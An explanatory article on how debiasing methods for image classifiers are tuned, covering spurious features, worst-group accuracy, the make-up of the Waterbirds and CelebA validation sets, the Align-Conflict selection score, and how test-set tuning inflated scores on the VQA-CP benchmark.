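# Tuning debiasing methods on minority-group validation data: does it make comparisons unfair?

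## Spurious features, worst-group accuracy and the role of the validation set

A spurious feature is a feature that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but does not define it. In the usual example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a classifier can learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, imagine a dataset in which 98% of the images show cows on grass. A grass detector can score 98% on that dataset and 0% on cows standing on a road. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a medical example in which a pneumonia detector based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. This worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals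 than at others.

Debiasing methods are training procedures that try to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature. Researchers judge them on examples where relying on the feature would lead to the wrong label, and this practice is uncontroversial. But most of these methods have settings, which researchers often choose by checking accuracy on more examples of the same kind. Researchers disagree about whether this makes comparisons between methods unfair, and much of the disagreement is about the make-up of the benchmarks, especially one called Waterbirds.

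### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. The spurious feature is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model that looks only at the background can classify 95% of the training images correctly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses the dataset as one of its five benchmarks.

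A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, which makes four groups here. *Group labels* record which group each example belongs to. An example is *aligned* if the spurious feature points to its correct label (a waterbird on water) and *conflicting* if it points to a wrong one (a waterbird on land). These definitions follow *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which uses the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting"; other papers use the term "minority groups".

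Sagawa and colleagues give the size of the training set and of its smallest group. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a later debiasing paper, has the full counts:

| Group | Kind | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
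| Total | | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| Share of conflicting examples | | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set but has more conflicting examples, 599 compared with 240. It includes 133 waterbirds on land for tuning, while the training set has only 56.

Sagawa and colleagues did this on purpose and said so. Had they kept the 95/5 mix, the validation set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single misclassified bird would move that group's accuracy by 7 points. They wanted a reliable measurement of the rare groups and stable settings for comparing methods, and they warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be "more challenging and noisy". (The balance is only between backgrounds, by the way. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds 933 to 266.)

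CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is the other image benchmark used throughout this literature. The label is blond or not-blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men, the rare group, make up just under 1% of both the training set and the validation set. So a researcher who tunes on CelebA gets group labels but no extra conflicting examples, while one who tunes on Waterbirds gets both.

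### Average, worst-group and unbiased accuracy

Write acc(g) for the share of examples in group g that the model classifies correctly, p(g) for the share of the data that belongs to group g, and G for the number of groups. Then:

- average accuracy = Σ p(g) · acc(g), summed over all groups
- worst-group accuracy = the smallest acc(g)
- unbiased accuracy = (1/G) · Σ acc(g)

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) call the last of these group-balanced accuracy. It equals the plain accuracy on a test set with the same number of examples from every group.

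*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ordinary classifier's accuracy on each Waterbirds group: 99.3% on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, is 97.3%. Unbiased accuracy is 85.4% and worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. Sagawa and colleagues also got an average of 97.3% from ordinary training, but their model's worst-group accuracy, the measure that debiasing research focuses on, was only 60.0%, more than twelve points lower.

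The weight that unbiased accuracy gives to conflicting examples depends on the number of classes. They get 50% of the weight in Waterbirds and 90% in Colored MNIST, where the label is one of ten digits and the spurious feature is one of ten colours, so only ten of the hundred digit-colour pairs are aligned.

### The methods that recur

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training examples. It does nothing to counter spurious features and serves as the baseline. Spurious features do not always harm its performance. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with 99% aligned examples. Networks trained to name the digit reached 50.3% unbiased accuracy, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Networks trained to name the colour reached 99.97%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does harm only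 if it is easier to learn than the label.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards groups with high loss. It needs a group label on every training example.

Learning from Failure (LfF), from Nam and colleagues, trains two networks at the same time. The biased network uses a loss function that favours easy examples, which are mostly aligned. The debiased network weights each example by L(b) / (L(b) + L(d)), where L(b) and L(d) are the biased and debiased networks' losses on that example. An example that the biased network gets badly wrong therefore has a weight close to 1.

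Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, is cruder. It trains an ERM model for T epochs (passes through the training data), collects the training examples that model misclassifies, then trains a fresh model on data in which each of those examples appears λ times. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land are about 16 times as frequent among the collected examples as in the training set.

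*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) changes the images rather than the weighting of examples. It takes a fully trained ERM model, masks the pixels that contributed most to each prediction, and fine-tunes the model on the masked images for one epoch, so that the model has to use other cues.

LfF, JTT and MaskTune use no group labels in training, but experiments with them may still use group labels elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tune JTT on a validation set with group labels, and Tsirigotis and colleagues object that methods in this supposedly unsupervised family still depend on such labels for validation.

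### What the validation set decides

Researchers fit a model's weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose how to train it. In this second step, called *model selection*, they train many candidates, score each on the validation set, and keep the best one. They run it on the test set only after making this choice.

Validation data can be used to choose among thousands of candidate models. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned the learning rate, weight decay (regularisation that penalises large weights), batch size and stopping epoch for every method, as well as T and λ for JTT. They tried 50 random combinations per method, training each for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, and used worst-group validation accuracy to pick both the combination and the epoch from up to 18,000 candidates per method.

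These choices can change worst-group accuracy substantially. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds with the default weight penalty and training to convergence. A penalty ten thousand times as strong, with a lower learning rate, raised it to 84.6%, and an extra term that compensates for small groups raised it to 90.5%. Average accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.6% and then to 93.7%, so anyone choosing among the three on average accuracy would have kept the default penalty.

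Method-specific settings need even more care, because some values switch the method off. JTT with λ set to 1, for example, is identical to ERM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that if the validation data share the bias of the training data and any combination in the search yields an ERM-like model, that model will probably have the best average accuracy and be selected, even though it has not been debiased.

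Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked a network's validation accuracy as it trained on Waterbirds. For part of training, accuracy on conflicting examples kept rising while accuracy on aligned ones fell and then recovered. That temporary fall lowered the average, so a researcher who stops training when average accuracy starts to fall will stop too early.

Even ERM, which has no debiasing settings to tune, varies widely in worst-group accuracy between studies. On Waterbirds it reached 63.7% in the grid search of Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and 85.5% in those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, although all three tuned it on worst-group validation accuracy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched over many more combinations of settings than Sagawa and colleagues did, which presumably explains much of the difference. This variation also makes it hard to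 tell how much ERM gains from correcting the benchmark's data. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found mislabelled birds in Waterbirds, and backgrounds that already had other birds in them, and report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 80.8% once they had fixed both. The faults are real, but the 60% is Sagawa and colleagues' figure for default settings, and tuning alone has taken ERM past 80.8% on the uncorrected images.

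### One validation set, two winners

Suppose a validation set has 950 aligned and 50 conflicting examples, the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, and we have two candidate models left to choose between.

| | Aligned | Conflicting | Average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 94.5% | 90% |

A has the higher average accuracy, 96.05% to 94.5%, but B leads by more than twenty points on balanced accuracy, which weights aligned and conflicting examples equally. B leads by 45 points on conflicting examples and A leads by 4 on aligned ones, but in the average, each point on aligned examples counts 19 times as much as a point on conflicting ones.

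The ranking on average accuracy flips once conflicting examples exceed 4/(4 + 45) of the validation set, or about 8%. So the choice between A and B depends on the score *and* on the data, and the common selection rules differ in both respects:

- *In-distribution validation* means selecting by average accuracy on data held out at random from the training distribution. It picks A.
- *Group-labelled validation* means selecting by worst-group or balanced accuracy on validation data with group labels, whatever the share of conflicting examples. It picks B.
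- *Out-of-distribution validation* means selecting on data with a larger share of conflicting examples than the training set. If that share is above 8%, plain average accuracy picks B, and nobody has to look at a group label. Where the validation data follow the test distribution, the usual name is *oracle selection*.

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy on the official Waterbirds validation set uses both group labels and out-of-distribution data. This remains normal practice. For instance, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chooses the hyperparameters and stopping point that give the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and cites Sagawa and colleagues as the precedent.

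B is the better model for anyone who expects to meet conflicting examples. Nobody cheated in the ordinary sense, since the test images are different and neither candidate trained on the validation set. But the conflicting validation examples break the correlation in the same way as the conflicting test examples, and B won because it did well on them. Delzer and Bender hold that validation sets with plenty of conflicting examples make tuning artificially simple and lead researchers to overestimate how robust a method is in practice. Methods like LfF are appealing because nobody has to label the shortcut, but here somebody who knew the shortcut picked the winner. It is therefore unclear what B's score on conflicting test examples shows.

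## How conflicting examples enter training and validation data

Model B looked better both with group labels on an ordinary validation set and with a validation set that had more conflicting examples. Papers tend to describe both as tuning on a validation set, but the first requires annotation and the second requires more conflicting examples, which are rare. Conflicting examples can also affect a result through the training set or, if researchers are careless, through the test set.

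### Four routes

Most debiasing benchmarks have some conflicting examples in the training set. Waterbirds, for instance, has 240. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the number. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) train on coloured digits with 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% conflicting examples. LfF and JTT depend on having such examples in the training set to upweight. When Liu and colleagues replaced each Waterbirds image that JTT had collected with a random training image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. So JTT needs a suitable number of images from each group, but it hardly matters which ones.

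A researcher can also put group labels on an ordinary held-out set, as people do with CelebA. The labels make it possible to score the existing conflicting examples separately but add no new ones, so there may be very few. Delzer and Bender selected models by average group accuracy on validation sets with hardly any minority examples, and found that the score was too optimistic and sometimes misleading about which hyperparameters were best. In one case, changing a single setting would have given a clearly better test result (81.1%), but another model had a better validation score. They think the scarcity of minority examples is the likely cause.

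Rebalancing the validation set avoids that problem. This was easy for Waterbirds because it only required pasting birds onto other backgrounds. With real photographs, the extra conflicting examples can often come only from the training set. A rebalanced set need not match the test set exactly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ColorMNIST, a two-class version of coloured digits. In its main experiment, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the training images, 50% of the validation images and 10% of the test images.

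Finally, a researcher can track a model's test accuracy during training and report the checkpoint that scores best. Researchers have documented this practice in visual question answering. It is harder to confirm in image debiasing, because a paper that doesn't state its selection rule may or may not have done this. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that the makers of DomainBed, a benchmark for a neighbouring field, suspected papers in that field of the same practice.

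Test-set selection differs from oracle selection even if the validation and test sets have identical proportions of every group. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80% on waterbirds on land. The test set has 642 such images, so each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 84% by luck. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the published accuracy would still include it. With a separate validation set, the same luck inflates only the validation score, and the chosen model's test score remains an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

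### More conflicting examples, or labels on the ones there are

Group labels let a researcher decide how much weight conflicting examples get in the validation score. A larger share of conflicting examples gives them more weight automatically. It also makes the measurement more precise, which labels cannot do. The two kinds of help can occur separately:

| Share of conflicting examples in validation | Score without group labels | Score with group labels |
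|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Average accuracy on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
| Larger than in training | Plain average accuracy on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |

The lower left cell is easy to overlook. Half of the official Waterbirds validation images are conflicting, so even a plain average over them would favour model B.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Their method, POTER, weights each training image by how well it fits a reference set taken from the validation data, then trains an ordinary classifier with those weights. The standard version uses group labels to build a reference set of 599 images, the same as the number of conflicting images in the Waterbirds validation set. It also selects models by worst-group accuracy,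 and it reaches 90.9% on the worst test group. A second version ignores the group labels, uses the whole validation set as the reference and selects models by mean accuracy. It still reaches 89.3% on the worst test group.

Removing the labels therefore lowered the score by 1.6 points. Jo and colleagues say that this version probably benefits from the fairly balanced validation set. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model selection, because POTER also uses the validation images to set its training weights, and the balance may have helped mostly in setting those weights.

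An older result seems to contradict the idea that a plain average over balanced validation data is enough to find a good model. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT and LfF on the balanced Waterbirds validation set. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5% when they tuned for average accuracy and 86.7% when they tuned for worst-group accuracy. For LfF, the figures were 44.1% and 78.0%.

The likely answer is that "average accuracy" has two meanings on Waterbirds. *DRoP* (2024), a paper on pruning training data, points out that Sagawa and colleagues calculate it by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the *training* set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same convention. Conflicting examples then count for 5% of the average, although they make up half of the images. (The calculation needs group labels, and uses them to undo the balance that somebody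 deliberately built in.)

Liu and colleagues' test averages follow this convention, since a plain average over the test set would put their ERM model at about 86%, not 97.3%. If they weighted the validation average the same way, the balanced set helped their "tuned for average" models only by making the measurement less noisy. That would fit with Jo and colleagues' result, but the weighting of the validation average is an inference.

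CelebA has no such ambiguity, because its validation set has nearly the same mix as its training set. Tuning for worst-group instead of average validation accuracy raised worst-group test accuracy from 40.6% to 81.1% for JTT and from 24.4% to 77.2% for LfF. Group labels alone can apparently add 40 points or more when conflicting examples are rare in the validation set too.

### Which selection rules papers used

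Lee and colleagues studied both kinds of lever, the number of conflicting examples and the selection rule, across many methods. They started with a survey of how four well-known debiasing papers chose their hyperparameters and checkpoints:

| Method | Stated selection rule | Largest share of conflicting training examples tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReBias | none | 1% |
| LfF | none | 5% |
| DisEnt | none | 5% |
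| EnD | validation set rebalanced to equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples | 5% |

ReBias trains a network to differ from a second network, which relies on colour and texture because it sees only small patches of the image. DisEnt creates artificial conflicting examples by recombining features inside the network. EnD uses labels for the spurious feature to separate it from the rest of what the network has learned. For the three methods without a stated rule, a reader cannot tell which of the four routes the experimenters used. The papers also differ in basic choices, such as the network used for Colored MNIST, so copying numbers from one paper to another is risky even apart from tuning.

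Lee and colleagues object to EnD's rebalancing for two reasons. First, moving conflicting examples from the training set to the validation set requires knowing which training examples are conflicting, and methods like LfF are designed for cases where nobody knows this. Second, each example moved leaves one fewer to train on, which matters most when the bias is strong. Their Waterbirds data with 0.5% conflicting examples has only 30 conflicting images across the training and validation sets, while a validation set of the usual size would need about 600 for half of it to be conflicting.

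### The Align-Conflict score

Their alternative is to leave the validation set as a random sample and change the score. Let *a* be the share of aligned validation examples that the model classifies correctly, and *c* the same for conflicting examples. The Align-Conflict score is the harmonic mean of the two:

AC = 2 · a · c / (a + c)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that uses only the background gets *a* = 100% and *c* = 0%, so its AC score is 0, while an ordinary mean would give it 50%. Model A from the earlier example (99% and 40%) scores 57.0%, and model B (95% and 85%) scores 89.7%. Because *a* and *c* are accuracies within each kind of example, the number of conflicting examples in the validation set affects the noise in the score but not its expected value.

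AC is a little more lenient than worst-group accuracy because it pools all conflicting examples. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by more than three to one. In a random validation sample from the same source, *c* mostly reflects accuracy on landbirds on water, so a model could do badly on waterbirds on land without lowering *c* much.

### The experiment

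Lee and colleagues compared ERM with eight debiasing methods, including the four in their survey. They used four datasets: Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, BFFHQ (faces, where the label is young or old and the spurious feature is gender) and BAR (photographs of actions, where the spurious feature is the location). Conflicting examples made up 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 20% of the data, except on BAR, where the shares were 1%, 5% and 20%. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. For the main comparison, they used the AC score to choose the learning rate and then the method's other settings. The test sets were unbiased, which means conflicting examples made up about 90% of the Colored MNIST test set and half of each of the others.

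This study uses a rebuilt version of Waterbirds. With 5% conflicting examples, it matches the official dataset in size and in the make-up of its training set, but its validation set has only 60 conflicting images instead of 599. Two papers can therefore both report results "on Waterbirds with 5% conflicting examples" even if ten times as many conflicting images were available for tuning in one as in the other.

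### More conflicting examples

On Colored MNIST, ordinary training improves enormously as conflicting examples become more common:

| Conflicting share | Conflicting training images | ERM, unbiased accuracy | LfF, unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 230 | 34.6% | 62.0% |
| 1% | 450 | 49.9% | 76.2% |
| 2% | 900 | 66.8% | 82.6% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 81.6% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 9,000 | 92.8% | 90.8% |

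ERM gains 58 points without any debiasing. LfF leads ERM by 27 points at the top of the table but trails it by 2 at the bottom, where ERM beats all eight debiasing methods. Bias still affects ERM when 20% of the examples are conflicting. It is about 7 points worse on conflicting digits than on aligned ones, and on Waterbirds at 20% the gap is almost 20 points.

Lee and colleagues changed the share of conflicting examples in the training and validation sets together, so either training or tuning could explain the higher accuracy at 20%, where they had 1,000 conflicting validation images to tune on instead of 30. Averaged over the nine methods, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST rises from 32.0% at a 0.5% share to 91.3% at 20% when they select by average validation accuracy, and from 41.3% to 91.3% when they select by AC score. The increase is at least 50 points under either rule, while switching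 rules at 0.5% adds about 9 points, so most of the improvement must come from training.

On BFFHQ and Waterbirds, by contrast, LfF has lower unbiased accuracy than ERM at every share of conflicting examples, even 0.5%. On the conflicting half of the Waterbirds test set, however, LfF beats ERM at every share, by 56.0% to 37.2% at 0.5% and by 72.0% to 69.5% at 20%. Its unbiased accuracy on Waterbirds is still lower because it loses more accuracy on aligned images than it gains on conflicting ones. The comparison between LfF and ERM therefore depends on the measure as well as on the share of conflicting examples.

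### A different selection rule

To measure the effect of the rule, Lee and colleagues selected models for all nine methods twice on the same validation images, once by average accuracy and once by AC score. The table gives accuracy on conflicting test examples, averaged over the methods, first with selection by average accuracy and then by AC score. The comparison did not include BAR.

| Conflicting share | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
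|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.3% → 35.2% | 51.1% → 51.3% | 33.3% → 52.1% |
| 1% | 39.5% → 51.1% | 58.3% → 59.8% | 36.1% → 54.8% |
| 2% | 58.6% → 63.3% | 66.1% → 68.3% | 34.4% → 54.9% |
| 5% | 79.4% → 79.6% | 76.2% → 79.1% | 42.8% → 61.1% |
| 20% | 90.4% → 90.5% | 90.7% → 91.2% | 65.1% → 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, using the AC score raises accuracy on conflicting images by 18 to 21 points at every share of conflicting examples up to 5%. Part of this gain is offset by lower accuracy on aligned images. At a 0.5% share, unbiased accuracy rises only from 60.8% to 66.4%, which implies that accuracy on aligned images fell from about 88% to 81%. The gain on conflicting images is still much larger than this loss, and it comes purely from labels, since the AC score adds no conflicting examples to the training or validation set.

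On BFFHQ the selection rule makes little difference, and almost none at the 0.5% share. The small number of conflicting validation images doesn't seem to explain this, since BFFHQ has 10 at that share and Waterbirds, where the gain is 19 points, has only 6. A selection rule can only help if the candidates with the best average accuracy differ from those that do best on conflicting examples. Perhaps they rarely differ on BFFHQ, but the published averages are not enough to tell.

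With six conflicting images, *c* can take only seven values, and one image changes it by almost 17 points. Surprisingly, such a coarse measurement still helps a lot. This coarseness may explain some of the instability. At 0.5%, ERM's accuracy on conflicting Waterbirds images is 37.2%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points over the five runs. Single results at this share are unreliable, although an average over nine methods with five runs each is steadier.

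The experiment shows that changing only the selection rule can greatly change reported accuracy, and that how much depends heavily on the dataset. It does not measure what rebalancing the validation set would add, because Lee and colleagues never varied the validation mix while keeping the training mix constant. A comparison between methods is unfair only if some gain more than others, which the averages in the table do not show.

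The AC score also requires labels. Somebody has to mark every validation image as aligned or conflicting, and with Waterbirds at 0.5% that means going through 1,199 images to find six. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that it is much less work than labelling the training set. That is true, but it doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know what the spurious feature is.

### What papers now say about their selection data

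Several papers from 2025 and 2026 give the selection rule that Lee and colleagues found missing. Park and colleagues, who are unusually explicit, list which baselines use group labels in training, in validation or not at all, with ERM among those that use none. They explain that they picked the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, so "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". Every method, including ERM, gets the same help. But the "unknown" next to ERM in their list describes how the method works, and they used group labels to choose the ERM model whose score they report.

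*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* sorts its baselines into three tiers: those that use group labels in training (Group DRO), those that use them only in validation (JTT and three others), and unsupervised ones (ERM and two others). The tiers reflect only the use of group labels, so a method in the unsupervised tier can still benefit from a validation set in which half of the images are conflicting.

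In their formal description of the problem, Jo and colleagues assume at the outset that a validation set with group labels is available and that it is drawn from the test distribution. The share of conflicting examples in the validation set should therefore be about the same as in the test set.

Descriptions of methods as "label-free" or "annotation-free" need more care. The abstract of *DeNetDM* presents a method that needs no bias annotations, and the results tables mark it as needing no group information. Under implementation details, however, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues write that they tuned it extensively on "a small unbiased validation set with bias annotations". Both statements can be true because the training procedure uses no such labels, but someone without annotations could not have reproduced the tuning. The paper also takes its baseline results for four of its five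 image datasets from earlier papers, along with whatever selection rules those papers used.

Knowledge of the spurious feature can enter through the choice of a single threshold. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for directions inside a trained network that correspond to spurious features and suppress those that score above 0.55. The scoring uses only class labels, but they chose 0.55 after checking, with masks that separate bird from background, that directions above it responded to Waterbirds backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. On CelebA they reused the Waterbirds settings without further tuning, and worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The CelebA result is better evidence of what the method can do when nobody knows the spurious feature, because the CelebA groups were not used to choose the threshold.

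The makeup of Vitry and colleagues' Waterbirds data is also unclear. They say that their held-out images come from the validation split and have the same spurious correlation as the training set, but in the official validation split the background is not correlated with the type of bird. Either they built their own split or their held-out images were more balanced than they thought.

Another option is to remove the setting that needs tuning. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, notes that methods for finding conflicting examples early in training depend on picking the right epoch, and that researchers typically pick it using group-labelled validation data. Kumar's method instead perturbs each training image after training has converged and checks whether the prediction flips, which happens far more often for conflicting examples. This avoids choosing an early epoch,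 and Kumar reports using no group labels at any stage. Rebalancing the training data with the examples the method found raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing used the true group labels.

*Rank2Replace* (2026) rules out the fourth route: "Test performance is never used for selection." It selects each model by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1 on validation data, and runs a separate search for each method under the same rule. Both scores are usually averaged over classes, and then they need no group labels. But on the official Waterbirds validation split, half of the images used to compute such a score would be conflicting, which readers couldn't tell from the score's name.

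## The case that tuning on conflicting examples defeats the test

Even a clearly stated selection rule can undermine a paper's result. The objection to tuning on conflicting examples starts from the purpose of a debiasing benchmark. Waterbirds, for example, is meant to simulate the situation of a developer who trains a classifier on whatever data are available, releases it, and only then discovers that it relied on a shortcut.

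A developer who foresaw the shift would have easier remedies than a debiasing method. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) note that some of their test sets are easy to solve by generating training examples that resemble the test examples. They choose not to do this and rely instead on general knowledge of the shortcuts a model is likely to take. Critics of tuning on conflicting examples want researchers to show the same restraint when they tune. A developer who did not foresee the shift has no examples of it, so if a researcher picks hyperparameters on such examples, the published score reflects information the developer lacks as well as the method itself.

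### How a setting can carry the missing knowledge

Tuning even one binary hyperparameter on conflicting examples can reveal which feature is spurious. Suppose a training set of coloured digits has no conflicting examples, so that colour and shape predict the label equally well. A method that uses no group labels trains two classifiers that both fit these data but disagree on other images, and a single binary setting decides which one to keep. In-distribution validation cannot separate the two classifiers, but a handful of conflicting validation examples can. Tuning on those examples selects the classifier that uses shape, which then gets an excellent test score, although the information that colour was spurious came from the validation examples and not from the training procedure.

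A real search can draw more than one bit of information from the validation data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose among 18,000 candidates, and such a choice can carry up to 14 bits. Waterbirds is less extreme than the example because its 240 conflicting training images also show that the background does not define the label. The validation set still helps determine how much weight those images should get.

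Tsirigotis and colleagues build the objection into their definition of the problem. They assume that training and validation data come from one distribution and that only the deployment data come from another. On this view, whoever proposes a robust algorithm should also say how to select models without bias labels, using the same kind of data as in training. (What a method loses without group labels is measurable, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it the "price of unawareness".)

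Some researchers outside image classification follow the same rule. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tunes every method on source data only, "as a practitioner must before deployment". It also describes a statistical correction, importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the loss on each validation example x by

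w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

This gives an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the error after a shift in the inputs. But calculating w requires knowing the distribution of the test inputs, which the developer in the story doesn't know. Defenders of tuning on conflicting examples reply that using some information about the shift is unavoidable.

### VQA-CP

The best-documented case comes from visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it and picks one of more than a thousand candidate answers. In VQA v2, the standard dataset, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The spurious feature is the question's first few words, from which a model can often guess the answer without using the image.

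Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") in 2018 to penalise such guessing. They sorted the questions of VQA v2 into 65 types by their opening words, grouped them by type and answer, and randomly assigned each group to a new training or test set. For questions that begin "What sport", for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

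In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues found that researchers had learned to score well on VQA-CP without achieving what it was meant to measure. For questions with a given opening, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so if "yes" is the dominant answer in training, "no" is dominant in the test set. Most published methods exploited this inversion, by design or by accident.

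VQA-CP also has no official validation set. A random slice of the training set has the same answer frequencies as the rest, so it cannot show how a model will do after the shift. Almost all authors therefore tuned on the test set. Some acknowledged the problem and said they had no alternative. A few held out training questions instead, and reported that these worked well enough for tuning or early stopping. Teney and colleagues object that the benchmark is supposed to simulate an unknown test distribution, so choosing settings on the test set defeats its purpose. They add that the danger is greater than in ordinary benchmarks, because the best settings for the test set probably differ a lot from the best settings for the training data.

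### Good scores from useless methods

To demonstrate this, they built several baselines with no practical use. The crudest counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in the training set, inverts those frequencies, and draws answers at random from the resulting distribution. It uses only the question type and ignores the image. Another takes an ordinary trained model and excludes its highest-scoring answer.

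The table gives accuracy in percent. The "In-domain" column covers 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set. The next four columns cover the VQA-CP test set, and the last is for the same method after retraining on VQA v2.

| Method | In-domain | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
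| Random answers | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 32.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary model, top answer forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

The best published methods in their comparison reached 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions. Inverted random answers beat them by more than 10 and 18 points, respectively. As a result, a model may do best on these questions before training or early in it, so using the test set to decide when to stop training can mean selecting a model that has learned little.

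Random answers work poorly on questions other than yes/no and number questions, because those have too many plausible answers. But a simple classifier can tell the three types apart more than 99% of the time, so a researcher could answer yes/no and number questions at random and use a real model for the rest. Judging by the category scores, yes/no questions make up about 29% of the test set and number questions about 15%. At those proportions, the strongest published method in the comparison would rise from 52.0% to about 58% if it answered those two types at random from inverted answer frequencies.

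### The random-image regulariser

The last two rows of the table matter most for tuning, because the random-image regulariser resembles methods that people had published in earnest. It pairs each training question with a randomly chosen image as well as the right one, and minimises

loss = (ordinary loss on the real pairs) + λ · (probability of the correct answer on the random pairs)

The idea is sensible, since a model given the wrong image has no good reason to give the right answer. But the penalty keeps falling until the probability of that answer reaches zero, well below chance. With a large enough λ, the model learns to avoid the answers that were common in training, which raises its score on VQA-CP.

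When Teney and colleagues chose λ by overall test accuracy, they settled on λ = 12, which raised that accuracy to 55.4%, from 38.8% for the ordinary model. This was higher than any published method in the comparison. Accuracy on the held-out training questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. On "other" questions, which are hard to game, test accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point. By the weights above, these questions account for about 0.1 of the 16.6 points gained overall.

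A weaker penalty (λ = 5) looks more like real progress. It raises test accuracy on "other" questions by 2 points and lowers in-domain accuracy on them by a little over 2. Teney and colleagues think a penalty near this strength may improve generalisation, but the effect doesn't show in overall test accuracy because the yes/no and number questions outweigh it. So tuning on the test set inflated the score and also favoured a less promising setting.

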